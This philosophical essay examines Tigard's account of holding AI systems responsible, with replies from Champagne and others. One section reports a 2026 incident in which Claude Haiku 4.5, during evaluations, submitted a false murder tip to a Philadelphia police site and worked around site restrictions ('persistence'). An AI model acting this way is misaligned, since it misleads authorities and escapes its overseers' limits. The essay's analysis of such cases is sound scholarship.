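# Daniel W. Tigard on How We Can and Cannot Hold Machines Responsible

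## What does it mean to hold someone responsible, and why ask it of machines?

People hold one another responsible by blaming, thanking, punishing and rewarding each other, and by demanding reasons. The philosopher Daniel W. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, asks which of these practices can sensibly extend to artificially intelligent systems. The question arises from what philosophers of technology call the responsibility gap, in which an autonomous machine causes harm and no one, human or machine, seems fairly responsible for it. Tigard answers that we can hold machines responsible in some ways but not others, using a theory of responsibility that other philosophers developed for people.

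Tigard worked in medical ethics before he turned to the ethics of machines. He wrote his doctorate at Tulane University on moral distress in medicine. His supervisor, according to Brandeis University's *Alumni Spotlight* (2020), was David Shoemaker, whose theory the paper adapts. Tigard was working on the paper in 2019 as a postdoctoral researcher in Aachen, and he had moved to the Technical University of Munich by the time it came out online on 10 June 2021. He is now an assistant professor at the University of San Diego, according to *Dr Daniel Tigard*, a profile by the research network Novel Beings.

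The *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics* published the paper with a commentary by the philosopher Marc Champagne and a short reply by Tigard, "Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities". Champagne doubts that treating a machine as responsible can make it responsible. Tigard's follow-up paper, "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap", was published first, in 2020. He has in mind the machines of about 2019, such as voice assistants, social robots for children and autonomous weapons.

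### The responsibility gap

The name comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), whose argument starts from control. A person is responsible for what she does only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives based on them. This rule settles most cases involving ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies what the device will do, and an operator who uses it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If the device departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is at fault.

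Machines that learn do not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores images of the terrain it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses those records to choose its route. It drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover stored the data that led it there only after landing. Matthias gives similar examples of an adaptive elevator that strands an executive on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting, and a robot dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child.

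In a conventional program, the programmer writes every line, so every error is hers and she can find it. A neural network stores what it has learned in a mass of numerical weights, which Matthias regarded as unreadable except by testing the network's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, often while already in use, so mistakes are part of the method and the designer has to allow them. Control therefore shifts gradually from the designer to the machine and its surroundings. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible. He thinks that giving up such machines is unrealistic and that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close this gap in responsibility.

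Some of Matthias's own remarks make the responsibility gap look smaller. Accidents already happen without anyone being at fault. If a technician on Earth loses a remotely driven rover in a sandstorm, nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. Matthias also concedes in a note that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive elevator without proper warnings. So his claim is about the particular act, the half-hour wait on the 34th floor, which no one chose or could have foreseen. Whether that leaves a moral gap depends on how much control responsibility requires.

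The worry is harder to dismiss when the stakes are high, and Robert Sparrow had raised it about autonomous weapons in 2007. Tigard describes a dilemma for anyone who wants to develop autonomous technology. They must scale back its use or at least keep humans overseeing it. Otherwise, society must quickly and drastically revise its moral and legal norms so that someone is responsible for avoidable harms.

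### Moral agency and moral responsibility

One solution is to count the machine itself as a moral agent. Moral agency is the capacity to act on moral reasons, and philosophers since Aristotle have usually taken it to require knowledge of what one is doing and control over it. The same requirements appear among the conditions for blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) entry lists three that most accounts share: the person helped cause the outcome, could consider the consequences, and acted freely. If responsibility requires both understanding and freedom, and a machine has neither, then the machine cannot be responsible.

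Tigard resists this by separating agency from responsibility. In a genuine moral dilemma, every available option is wrong in some way, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two dying patients. She knows exactly what she is doing and decides freely, so she is fully a moral agent, yet it may be inappropriate to blame her for the death of the patient she did not treat.

A critic could say that the doctor is responsible for her choice but not blameworthy for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry notes that some responsible behaviour may deserve neither praise nor blame. Even if the example works, it shows only that full agency is not enough for blame. To make his case about machines, Tigard needs to show that some forms of responsibility are possible without full agency.

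Ordinary practice gives him some support for that. Tigard observes that people who plead ignorance are trying to escape responsibility by denying their agency, and that the usual reply, "you should have known", treats them as agents again so that they can be blamed. He adds that research on implicit bias, the attitudes that influence people unnoticed, suggests that very few of us are moral agents in the demanding sense, yet people still blame each other.

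In discussing machines, Tigard draws on Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, whose book *Moral Machines* appeared in 2009. They call an AI system that makes morally significant decisions an artificial moral agent, and they think such systems are inevitable. These systems can have functional morality, which means they behave in morally significant ways without the understanding and freedom of a full moral agent. A program that ranks patients for treatment might qualify, since its output affects who gets care, though it doesn't understand illness or fairness.

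Functional morality lets Tigard place some machines between simple tools, such as hammers, and persons. This alone does not close the responsibility gap, because an injured patient still would not know whom to blame if we called the ranking program an artificial moral agent. Tigard grants that the label may only postpone the problem. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had already tried to widen the concept of agency to include machines. Tigard follows their approach for a while, then shifts his focus from what machines are to what people do when they hold others responsible.

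### Strawson and the stranger on the subway

That turn comes from P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1963). Strawson asked whether blame would still make sense if determinism were true, meaning that earlier causes fix everything that happens. He thought those debating this had lost sight of what it is like to be involved with other people. We care a great deal about whether others act towards us with good will, ill will or indifference, and we respond with resentment, gratitude, forgiveness or hurt feelings. He called these responses the reactive attitudes.

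Strawson used the example of someone treading on your hand, and Tigard uses a stranger who steps on your toe in the subway. Your toe hurts equally whether the train lurched and threw the stranger off balance or he stamped on you out of contempt. But you will resent the stamp in a way you will not resent the stumble, because resentment responds to the attitude behind the act, and the stumble reveals no bad attitude.

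Strawson then sorted the considerations that make resentment go away into two kinds. Some excuse the act. "He was pushed" means that you can still demand regard from the stranger, but that he did not fail to give it. Others exempt the agent. "He's only a child" means that the demand itself was out of place. We tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards people we exempt, and see them as people to manage, treat or train. Strawson wrote that you can fight someone you see this way but cannot quarrel with him. The objective attitude leaves room for fear or pity but not for resentment or gratitude.

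Machines seem the most obvious candidates for the objective attitude, since people repair them, retrain them or switch them off. But Strawson was writing only about human beings, and he did not think the two attitudes entirely exclude each other, even in a single situation. Matthias had cited Strawson on his first page for one of two ways to understand what a judgment of responsibility means, but he then made responsibility depend entirely on control.

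### Which comes first, being responsible or holding responsible?

Suppose the stranger did stamp on your toe, and you resent him. On the property view, also called response-independence, he was responsible before you felt anything, because of certain facts about him, such as that he knew what he was doing and could have avoided it. In resenting him, you at best recognize that he was responsible. On the process view, or response-dependence, holding people responsible comes first, and we have to understand the stranger's responsibility through the practice of resenting, excusing and forgiving.

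The property view is more popular because of a simple objection to the idea that our practice of holding people responsible settles who is responsible. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza pointed out that a society would be making a mistake if it declined to hold women and minorities responsible, or if it held people with profound intellectual disabilities responsible. If the practice settles the facts, it is hard to see what the mistake could be. It would also follow that a community could make toasters responsible by resenting them.

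Shoemaker (2017), in *Response-Dependent Responsibility*, answers with an analogy to humour. He proposes that something is funny if it merits amusement, regardless of who laughs. Defining the funny as whatever people laugh at is implausible, because a whole audience can laugh at something that is not funny. It is also hard to find a property, such as incongruity, that all funny things share and unfunny things lack. Shoemaker treats blame in the same way and asks whether anger fits its target. A response fits if it is correct for its target, whether or not people actually feel it. A defender of the process view can therefore say that people who resent toasters are wrong.

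This brings the process view close to the property view. Both sides can agree that the stranger's contempt makes your resentment fitting, but they disagree about why. For a defender of the property view, contempt counts because it helps make the stranger responsible in the first place. For Shoemaker, it counts because human anger, by its nature, responds to things like contempt, and no further fact explains why it does.

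Tigard builds on the process view, and he commends the work of Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, from which Shoemaker takes the idea of fittingness. To settle whether we can hold a machine responsible, we would therefore need to know both its inner properties and which human responses could fit it.

### Three kinds of responsibility

Philosophers have come to think that different responses of this kind correspond to different kinds of responsibility. In a 1996 article, Gary Watson distinguished two "faces" of responsibility, attributability and accountability. An action is attributable to someone when it shows, as Levy puts it in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, "who she is and where she stands on questions of value". Accountability involves making demands on other people and treating those who fail to meet them adversely, so it raises a question of fairness that attributability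 does not. For example, the cruelty of a man who grew up amid brutality may truly be his own, while it remains doubtful whether others can fairly make him suffer for it.

Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, added a third kind of responsibility, answerability, which concerns a person's reasons. He argued that T. M. Scanlon's influential theory of responsibility conflated it with attributability. In his 2015 book *Responsibility from the Margins*, Shoemaker tied each kind to a pair of emotions. Attributability concerns character, meaning a person's cares and commitments, and calls for admiration or disdain. Answerability concerns judgment and goes with pride and regret. Accountability concerns the regard people show for others and goes with gratitude and anger.

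Tigard gives the example of a friend who misses a weekly meeting. You may conclude that she is unreliable, or that the friendship matters less to her than you had thought. This is a judgment of her character, and it is sound only if her absence expressed something lasting about her. You may instead ask her why she went elsewhere. In asking, you presume that she weighed reasons, and if she was taking a neighbour to hospital, her answer may satisfy you completely. Or you may be angry that she left you sitting there, and want her to see what she did to you. One of these responses can be justified when another is not. For example, if she stayed away on a whim that was unlike her, her absence reveals little about her character, but she has still slighted you.

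Shoemaker's main evidence for keeping the kinds of responsibility separate comes from people who seem to be fitting targets of some of these responses but not others. Talbert (2016), in *Responsibility from the Margins*, a review of Shoemaker's book, explains how the theory treats psychopathy, the best-known case. A psychopath has cares and commitments, so his cruelty is attributable to him and disdain for it is fitting. Anger is not fitting, because in being angry, in Shoemaker's sense, we demand that the wrongdoer appreciate what he has done to someone, and a person without empathy cannot grasp that demand. The psychopath is also largely not answerable on moral matters, because answering for a choice requires being able to say why one made it rather than another, and he has trouble seeing other people's interests as reasons at all.

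Shoemaker also suggests that some autistic people may be answerable but not accountable, and that some people with mild intellectual disabilities are accountable but not answerable, since a person may judge poorly and still be moved by "look what you did to her". If he is right, someone who falls short of full moral agency can be responsible in one way while exempt in another, which Tigard could not show from the moral dilemma. Extending this to machines is still a large step, because everyone in Shoemaker's cases has a mind, and even the psychopath cares about something.

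Talbert doubts that anger depends so heavily on making its target understand. People are angry at the dead, and at hardened mafiosi who will never understand what they did wrong, and the anger doesn't seem misplaced in either case. Shoemaker could say that the mafioso keeps a dormant capacity for empathy, but that reply is weaker for the dead, who may once have been able to recognise their wrongs but no longer can. Talbert suspects that some anger is simply a response to unjustifiable cruelty by another intelligent being, whether or not that being could ever take part in a moral conversation. On his account, blame could be fitting even if its target cannot understand it, but the target would still have to be capable of cruelty.

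## Which ways of holding responsible does Tigard aim at machines?

Tigard works out which practices can apply to machines by arguing with Robert Sparrow, who concluded that nobody could properly be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an AI-piloted aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has identified them correctly, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the pilot is an AI.

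The programmers are at fault if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and a machine that learns will make choices they could not predict. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer seems a better candidate, since an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place. But unlike a shell, the machine chooses its target, and the more it really does choose, the less the officer controls what happens. At some point it becomes unfair to blame her. Sparrow also rules out blaming the machine itself, because he doubts that anyone could punish it.

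He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because fighting a just war requires that we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes. If we can't, he writes, we treat our enemies like vermin. He compares the machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them, yet don't understand what they are doing well enough to be responsible themselves.

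### Unfair or impossible?

Tigard first objects that Sparrow moves between two claims. Sparrow writes that when an agent acts autonomously, "it is not possible to hold anyone else responsible for its actions", but elsewhere he says only that it would be unfair. He makes both claims in consecutive sentences when he discusses the officer. The claims differ because an army can easily hold an officer responsible for something she did not control, even if that is unfair. If unfairness is the only obstacle, the responsibility gap is a problem about how we choose to direct our practices, and we might choose differently.

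Sparrow does make this slide, but he doesn't need the stronger claim, because unfairness is enough for his argument. He requires that someone can *justly* be responsible for deaths in war, and he concludes that autonomous weapons are unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

The distinction matters more if the officer volunteers. It is unfair to impose blame on someone for what she could not control, but less clearly so if she agreed to bear it. Tigard cites a 2015 proposal by Marc Champagne (later a commentator on Tigard) and Ryan Tonkens that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Tigard had made a similar suggestion about medicine, where he thinks doctors should often take the blame for errors and even for unavoidable harms.

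Some of what Sparrow says allows for this. He says the respect we owe our enemies requires that someone "accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible" for killing them. A signature might satisfy that. But he also thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know the reasons for the death, and the person who signed cannot give them, because she had reasons for sending the aircraft but none for bombing those particular men. How freely she signed also matters, since a junior officer ordered to accept responsibility has hardly volunteered.

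### Must punishment hurt?

Sparrow also considers punishing the machine itself. People might dock its wages if it earned any, confine it, restrain it through its programming, damage it or destroy it. This might satisfy a desire for revenge, but Sparrow doubts that it would be punishment, because he thinks punishment must make its target suffer in a way that matters to us morally. Suppose we punished the aircraft and then found that another one had dropped the bomb. If we had really punished it, we would feel that we had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation. A machine that could be wronged in this way would be a moral person, so if we sent such machines to war in place of human soldiers, we would still have soldiers to mourn.

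Tigard replies that this takes for granted a retributive view, on which punishment gives wrongdoers the suffering they deserve. He asks us to think of a psychopath who smiles through his prison sentence. We would still say that the state had punished him, so perhaps a machine's inability to suffer does not rule out punishing it either. (Champagne would object that "suffering" has two senses here.)

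The smiling prisoner shows that punishment doesn't have to cause distress. But he still can't go where he likes or see whom he likes, and he is spending years of his life in a cell. These are losses to him even if he doesn't mind them. For the comparison to work, a grounded drone would need interests of its own that the grounding sets back.

Corporations are a better example, which Tigard mentions in a note, crediting an anonymous reviewer. Courts fine companies although it is implausible that a company could respond in the way Sparrow requires. However, a fine costs the shareholders money, and managers may lose their jobs. Those people can mind being penalized and change what they do, but a drone has no members who could.

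In a note, Sparrow considers alternatives to retribution. He thinks deterrence also requires suffering, but rehabilitation may not. Tigard's positive proposal is closest to rehabilitation.

### What people can do to a machine

Tigard accepts several ways of holding a machine responsible. If the program that ranks patients for treatment wrongly put older patients near the bottom of the list, the hospital could hold it responsible by confining it to one department, forbidding it to use age, or having engineers rewrite its code. If the program can learn, staff could also mark bad rankings as bad and reward good ones. Tigard also accepts that people may take responsibility on a machine's behalf, and he likens his account to Helen Nissenbaum's 1990s proposal that software producers be strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault.

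Signals of disapproval matter most to his case, because they come closest to ordinary blame. Tigard cites research on machines that recognise human emotion, including Amazon's work on its voice assistant Alexa. A machine that could detect a user's anger might treat it as a reason to behave differently. He connects this with what Wallach and Allen call bottom-up moral development, in which a system learns moral behaviour from experience instead of following a programmer's rules. He expects sanctions to work less well on an AI system that surpasses humans in general intelligence.

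Tigard finds it odd to attribute an action to a machine's character. He keeps accountability but drops the empathy that Shoemaker thought it required, asking only that the machine register the response and adjust. He also grants that machines may not be responsible at all on a strict property view.

Dropping empathy is a large change, because Shoemaker's psychopath was exempt from anger for lacking it. If we waive that condition for machines, we need to know why the psychopath does not also become accountable. Tigard could say that this is a different practice that resembles accountability and serves some of the same purposes, but then it is less clear that Shoemaker's theory supports it.

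### Repair or blame?

Most of the responses Tigard lists look like replacing a car's faulty brakes, which nobody thinks of as holding the car responsible. Confining, restricting and rewriting a machine are all ways of managing it, and they belong with Strawson's objective attitude more than with resentment.

Tigard partly concedes the point in his notes. Citing R. Jay Wallace's *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), he says that theories that justify punishment by its good consequences do not fully explain the attitudes involved in blame, and might not properly separate wrongdoers from everyone else. He says that he was looking for general mechanisms that work on many kinds of object, and that these "admittedly will deviate" from the responsibility we ascribe to one another.

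The difficulty of separating wrongdoers is especially clear with software. If the hospital retrains its program to get better rankings, it has the same reason to retrain an identical copy that has not yet ranked anyone. What the first copy did is evidence of a fault, but it isn't a reason to retrain only that copy. Sparrow's test gives the same result, because engineers who retrained the wrong program by mistake would have wasted time but would not owe the program an apology.

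A defender of Tigard could say that correcting a machine through criticism differs from repairing it. Cogley argues in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* that human behaviour is too varied for robots working among people to rely on fixed rules, so they would have to learn from moral criticism. He calls the internal state that would make this possible "machine guilt". The robot would represent that it had done something wrong and how serious it was, and these representations would cause it to revise how it judged similar actions in future. Cogley thinks human guilt does at least part of this, and that a machine could do it without feeling pain.

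This would give Tigard a real distinction between criticizing a machine and repairing it. Criticism would work through the program's own assessment of what it did, whereas rewriting its code changes the program regardless of that assessment. But most of the responses on his list would still count as repair. The distinction also depends on the machine representing its action as *wrong*, not merely as something that led to a bad score. A dog can learn from a sharp "no" without representing what it did as wrong. Cogley describes robots with these abilities as a long way off and thinks whether we would have reason to punish them depends on why we punish people.

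### Can a machine be ruthless?

Tigard may have set aside character-based responsibility too early. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that attributability is a kind of responsibility that some AI systems can have. They compare Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit, with Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal. On a dark, narrow lane, Travis finds a man lying in the road, works out that stopping would take time and that nobody will know, and drives over him. Tesber makes the same inference and does the same thing. Travis is plainly ruthless. If his indifference to the man's life is what makes him ruthless, it is hard to see why Tesber's indifference would not make it ruthless too.

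The obvious answer is that a car cannot be indifferent in the way a man can, and in an earlier paper Tigard treated talk of a machine's indifference as metaphorical. Altehenger and colleagues try to make such talk literal with a theory from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. On this theory, someone is blameworthy for an action if it is explained by a desire for something bad or by the lack of a desire for something good. So they need to show that Tesber can have desires and that a missing desire explains what it did.

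For the first step, they review the main theories of desire. If a desire is a disposition to do whatever one expects will bring about a certain result, Tesber desires profit. The same follows if a desire is a state whose function is to cause such actions, since designers can give a machine states with functions. Arpaly and Schroeder themselves identify desires with the workings of a reward-based learning system, and many AI systems learn from reward. Only a theory that ties desire to feelings such as pleasure leaves open whether Tesber desires profit.

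The second step needs more care, because almost anything can be described as happening for lack of something. Rain and a gift of eternal life from aliens would both have saved failed crops, but we attribute the failure only to the lack of rain, because only rain was a realistic possibility. Altehenger and colleagues argue that a desire not to kill people was a realistic possibility for Tesber too, since its designers could easily have given it one. They think this also explains why their theory doesn't make toddlers and dogs blameworthy, because biology prevents them from having such a desire.

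They also answer the objection that a machine only has the values its engineers gave it. Travis would still be ruthless if neuroscientists had made him so by tampering with his brain. Likewise, Tesber is ruthless even if its engineers made it so. They think it is fitting to judge Tesber negatively in moral terms and to disapprove of it without anger, but they do not claim that it deserves punishment.

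Altehenger and colleagues' argument is better than Tigard's in one respect, because they separate whether blaming a machine is useful from whether the machine is blameworthy. Blame might be useful as a protest, or as a way of starting a conversation among bystanders, even if its target had done nothing to merit it. Tigard justifies his sanctions mainly by their usefulness, which leaves open whether they are fitting.

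But their argument relies on a thin notion of caring. Shoemaker, whose theory Tigard uses, identifies caring with a disposition to feel certain emotions, and the three philosophers set that account aside because they don't want to claim that AI systems have emotions. So Tigard can still consistently find it odd to speak of a machine's character. Their treatment of dogs is also strange. They consider Tesber blameworthy and the dog not, partly because an engineer could easily have made Tesber better, which sounds like a reason to blame the engineer.

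### Asking the machine why

Tigard turned to the practice of demanding reasons in the same year as the paper on artificial moral responsibility. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (Tigard, 2021) starts from John Danaher's worry that automation cuts people off from what happens around them. Tigard proposes that some devices should be able to recognise a demand for an answer and respond to it. In his example, an elderly woman notices her lights dimming and asks her robotic assistant why, and it tells her that she sleeps better when night-time conditions begin at seven.

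Tigard directs the demand for an answer at the device itself. Other philosophers, such as Mark Coeckelbergh, had argued that since only humans can give reasons, humans should answer for what machines do. Tigard does not want to excuse those people, but he thinks something is lost when we can only ask a stand-in. He borrows Michael McKenna's view of responsibility as a conversation: someone acts, the person affected responds, and the one who acted then gives an account. That conversation works best directly between the two parties, and it is the devices that people deal with every day.

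Tigard asks for much less than a technical explanation. If a music app recommends an unfamiliar band, its user may only want to hear that she liked similar music before, or that a record label paid for the recommendation. Sometimes an excuse or an acknowledgement would do. Asking for so little makes the proposal practical, but it weakens the connection with responsibility. Shoemaker's answerability concerns a person's judgment, but an answer can satisfy the user without showing anything about how the device reached its decision.

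Tigard calls technological answerability an analogue of the human kind, says that being truly answerable is tied to distinctly human capacities, and does not insist that we build such devices. He also sets accountability aside, and again finds it implausible that a machine's behaviour could express an underlying character. So of the three kinds of responsibility, in the later paper he extends only answerability to machines, and in a reduced form.

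### The false tip in Philadelphia

A 2026 incident gives some idea of how people use these practices when a machine misbehaves. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it only in October, when Anthropic told them.

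News headlines described Claude as the one who submitted the false tip, but the police directed their complaint at people. They said technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, also reported that Anthropic had not informed them for months. Neither complaint requires the machine to be responsible for anything. Nobody at Anthropic chose to send a false tip, which is the sort of fact that leads Matthias to see a responsibility gap. But somebody did choose to let a model make up tasks and perform them on live websites, and the delay in telling the police was an ordinary human failing.

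Anthropic also did the answering, explaining that most of the incidents in its report were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. That sounds a little like a character trait, and Altehenger and colleagues might take such a pattern as evidence of what a system cares about. They would still need to show that the model lacked some desire, such as a desire not to deceive, and that this lack explained its behaviour. A model could also keep going because it misunderstood which actions had real effects.

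Anthropic's response included two measures from Tigard's list. The company said it was modifying its training to make further misbehaviour less likely, and it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Restricting where a machine may operate is one of the sanctions Tigard has in mind. But according to Anthropic's own report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), the suspension applied to all such evaluations, so it also covered models that had done nothing wrong. A measure aimed at Haiku 4.5 in particular, wherever people used it, would have looked more like a penalty. And if the training changes reach only later models, Anthropic is not correcting the model that sent the tip. Both measures make sense as precautions, and calling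 them sanctions would not help explain why the company took them.

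## Does holding a machine responsible make it responsible?

A company can restrict or retrain a model without deciding whether the model was responsible for what it did. Champagne (2021), in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, thinks Tigard has skipped that question. Ontology is the study of what exists and what it is like, and Champagne objects that Tigard describes how we might usefully treat machines without first establishing what they are. He leaves open the possibility of artificial moral responsibility, but thinks philosophers should accept the idea only after doing the metaphysics.

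Tigard also gives a reason to distrust our urge to blame machines. The urge may come more from a machine's appearance than from anything it did. A missile with an angry face painted on it seems to be hunting its target. People may be readier to blame a robot with a jointed arm than a cast-iron crane, though either can kill a worker. Designers increasingly make robots look and sound human because this stirs our feelings.

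### The nurse and the traveller

Champagne starts with how people ordinarily justify blame. If you ask someone why she holds a man responsible for a death, she will say that he *is* responsible. He became a murderer when he killed, even if nobody ever finds out. When we judge him, we are trying to correctly identify a fact that already existed.

Champagne uses a 2019 news story to show how much people care about such facts. Health officials in Quebec discovered that a woman who had worked as a nurse for 20 years, sometimes in the operating room, apparently had no nursing degree. When she signed up for a training course, an official noticed that the age listed under her licence number was not hers. Nobody had evidence that she had done the job badly. The president of Quebec's order of nurses said only that she *could* have done something with serious consequences. Champagne concludes that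 people want to know whether someone is what she seems to be, even when it has made no practical difference, and he expects them to feel the same about machines.

The example helps him less than it might seem. A nurse, in the relevant sense, is someone licensed by a professional body, so the status this woman lacked was itself the product of a social practice. Her colleagues and patients treated her as a nurse for two decades, but she wasn't one because she didn't meet the practice's own rule. A defender of the process view could say that responsibility similarly depends on our practices, yet everyone can be wrong about a particular case.

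Champagne's main argument is an analogy in which you are on holiday in China when officials arrest you for spying and demand to know where a secret briefcase is. You truthfully say that you don't know, which is also what a spy would say. State television broadcasts the story, and more than a billion people blame you. You are still not blameworthy, because you lack the mental states that would make you so. Champagne says that robots lack them too, even if their replies are indistinguishable from a person's. He argues that if blame were enough to make a robot responsible, the blame of a billion people would be enough to make you know where the briefcase is.

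### Suffering and stated reasons

Champagne then turns to punishment. Tigard had written that some of those we punish "suffer the consequences" even if they cannot experience suffering as people do. Champagne replies that "suffer" has two meanings, and that robots can suffer only in the sense that a bridge suffers damage in a flood, without feeling anything. He expects us to find robot trials even more absurd than medieval trials of inanimate objects. The "blank check" proposal he made with Tonkens, in which a person accepts blame in advance for what a weapon does, still requires a human to suffer. He suggests that values may come from having a perishable body, in which case a machine with nothing to gain or lose would not be a candidate for responsibility.

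This is a stronger objection to punishing machines than to demanding reasons from them. Champagne argues separately that a robot could report a goal without understanding why it is worth pursuing. For example, engineers could easily make a warehouse robot report that it needs to hold an object so that a scanner can read the barcode. Champagne compares this to an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom. Iron reliably responds to some surroundings by rusting, but it does not think of the world as wet, and it still would not if it were given a voice.

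The explanation may also be false. Champagne quotes the roboticists Edmonds and colleagues, who reported that the parts of a robot's model that lead people to trust it are not necessarily the parts that make it perform well. A robot could therefore act on one set of principles and cite another because people prefer to hear it.

People also invent reasons after the fact, but we can still ask them for reasons because the ones they give are often the ones they acted on. Researchers can test whether this is true of a particular machine, and engineers could try to build explanations from the same process that produces the behaviour. Champagne gives us good grounds to check what machines tell us, but one robot's unreliable explanations do not show that every machine's explanations must be unreliable.

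### Tigard takes a side

In the first paper, Tigard presented the property view and the process view as two extremes and declined to choose between them. In *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), he sides with theorists who treat holding responsible as prior to being responsible, though he says in a note that some combination of the two views is more plausible than either extreme. He agrees with Champagne that our responses track real features of the people we respond to, but denies that those features alone amount to responsibility.

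When a friend skips plans with you, you're annoyed at something real about her, perhaps how little the plans mattered to her. But this counts against her only because of what you expect from each other. A stranger across town may care just as little about your evening, and you have no complaint against him. Elsewhere, Tigard says that such reactions depend largely on our social roles, our relationships, and the rights and duties we ascribe.

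A defender of the property view can accept all of this. She is your friend and she agreed to meet you, and these are also facts about her that hold whether or not you get annoyed. So the example shows that responsibility depends on relationships, but not yet that it depends on our responses.

Tigard answers the story of the unlicensed nurse in Quebec from the patient's point of view, arguing that someone who needs help may be glad of it whatever the nurse's credentials. This seems right, but gratitude is a response to good will, and the nurse may have had plenty of that without a license. A robot nurse could meet every official standard, and we would still wonder whether it had any good will to be grateful for.

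Tigard's example is the Knightscope K5, a security robot that ran over a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford shopping center in California in 2016. He thinks that our moral communities now include artificial agents, and that we should therefore take our relationships with them seriously. A parent who saw the accident might be furious with the robot. But you resent a stranger who stamps on your toe because of the contempt behind it, and nothing suggests that the K5 had any attitude towards the boy. Anger at the company would be easier to justify if it had deployed the robot around toddlers without proper testing. The accident shows that machines can provoke moral responses, which Champagne accepts.

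Tigard writes that AI systems are not close enough to us in kind to be candidates for the same sorts of responsibility, and he points out that his subtitle includes the word "cannot". He does not say that we *should* hold machines responsible, or that we can do so in the way we hold adults responsible. So part of the dispute is about words. Champagne compares the real and the artificial to gold and fool's gold. Tigard could agree that machine responsibility differs in kind from ours and still think it worth having.

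They also disagree about whether people will accept the idea. Champagne predicts that they won't, because the property view has "simply been around for too long". He says we want real wood in our living rooms and real nurses in our hospitals. Tigard calls him "simply mistaken", given Strawson's enormous influence. But Strawson has mainly influenced philosophers, and Champagne's prediction is about human culture in general. Even if Champagne is right about what people will accept, the property view's age and popularity don't show that it is true.

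### Can a billion people be wrong?

The case of the traveller does not refute every version of the process view. Champagne's last step is unfair, because nobody who holds the view thinks that being blamed can make you know where a briefcase is. But the case is a good objection without that step. If being responsible just meant that people hold you responsible, you would be responsible for spying you never did. This refutes any version of the process view on which you are responsible whenever enough people blame you.

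It does not refute Shoemaker's version, which requires blame to be fitting. The billion viewers are angry because they believe you spied. You didn't, so their anger is unfitting, no matter how many of them share it.

The traveller is also an awkward analogy for a robot. In Strawson's terms, the traveller has an excuse, because the viewers are wrong only about what this ordinary responsible adult did. If blaming the K5 is a mistake, it is a mistake about what kind of thing the K5 is, and the robot should be exempt from blame altogether. Champagne moves from the traveller's case to the robot's by adding that robots lack the relevant mental states. That may well be true of the K5, but the spying case doesn't support it.

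Fittingness also affects how much we can learn from the way people treat robots. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think that psychological studies in which people blame robots pose "the greatest threat" to authors like Tigard, who would have to consider seriously whether we should blame robots. This would follow if typical reactions settled who is responsible. But in a note, Oimann and Tollon give an example that points the other way. Someone sees something long and brown in the water, takes it for a snake and is afraid. Her fear is reasonable from her point of view, but it is not fitting if the thing is a piece of wood. Someone who blames a robot could be making the same sort of mistake.

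It is also strange to call these studies a threat to Tigard in particular. Oimann and Tollon write that nobody has seriously advocated holding robots responsible, but they list Tigard's *Artificial Moral Responsibility* among the exceptions in a note. Someone who thinks we can hold machines responsible in some ways might welcome evidence that people already try.

### What fittingness brings back

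If blame has to be fitting, Champagne gets much of what he asked for, because we must find out whether a machine can show good or ill will before we know whether resenting it makes sense. Someone who held the property view and thought responsibility requires a capacity for ill will would count exactly the same people and machines as responsible.

The process view is still distinctive in how it identifies the properties that matter. Matthias began with control and asked who had it, whereas Shoemaker begins with our responses and asks what each would have to be about to be fitting. This suits Tigard, because a machine that we cannot fittingly resent might still be a fitting target for a demand for reasons. But it does not allow him to drop a requirement, such as empathy, just because machines cannot meet it. If he has in mind a weaker response than anger, he still has to say what makes that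 response fitting.

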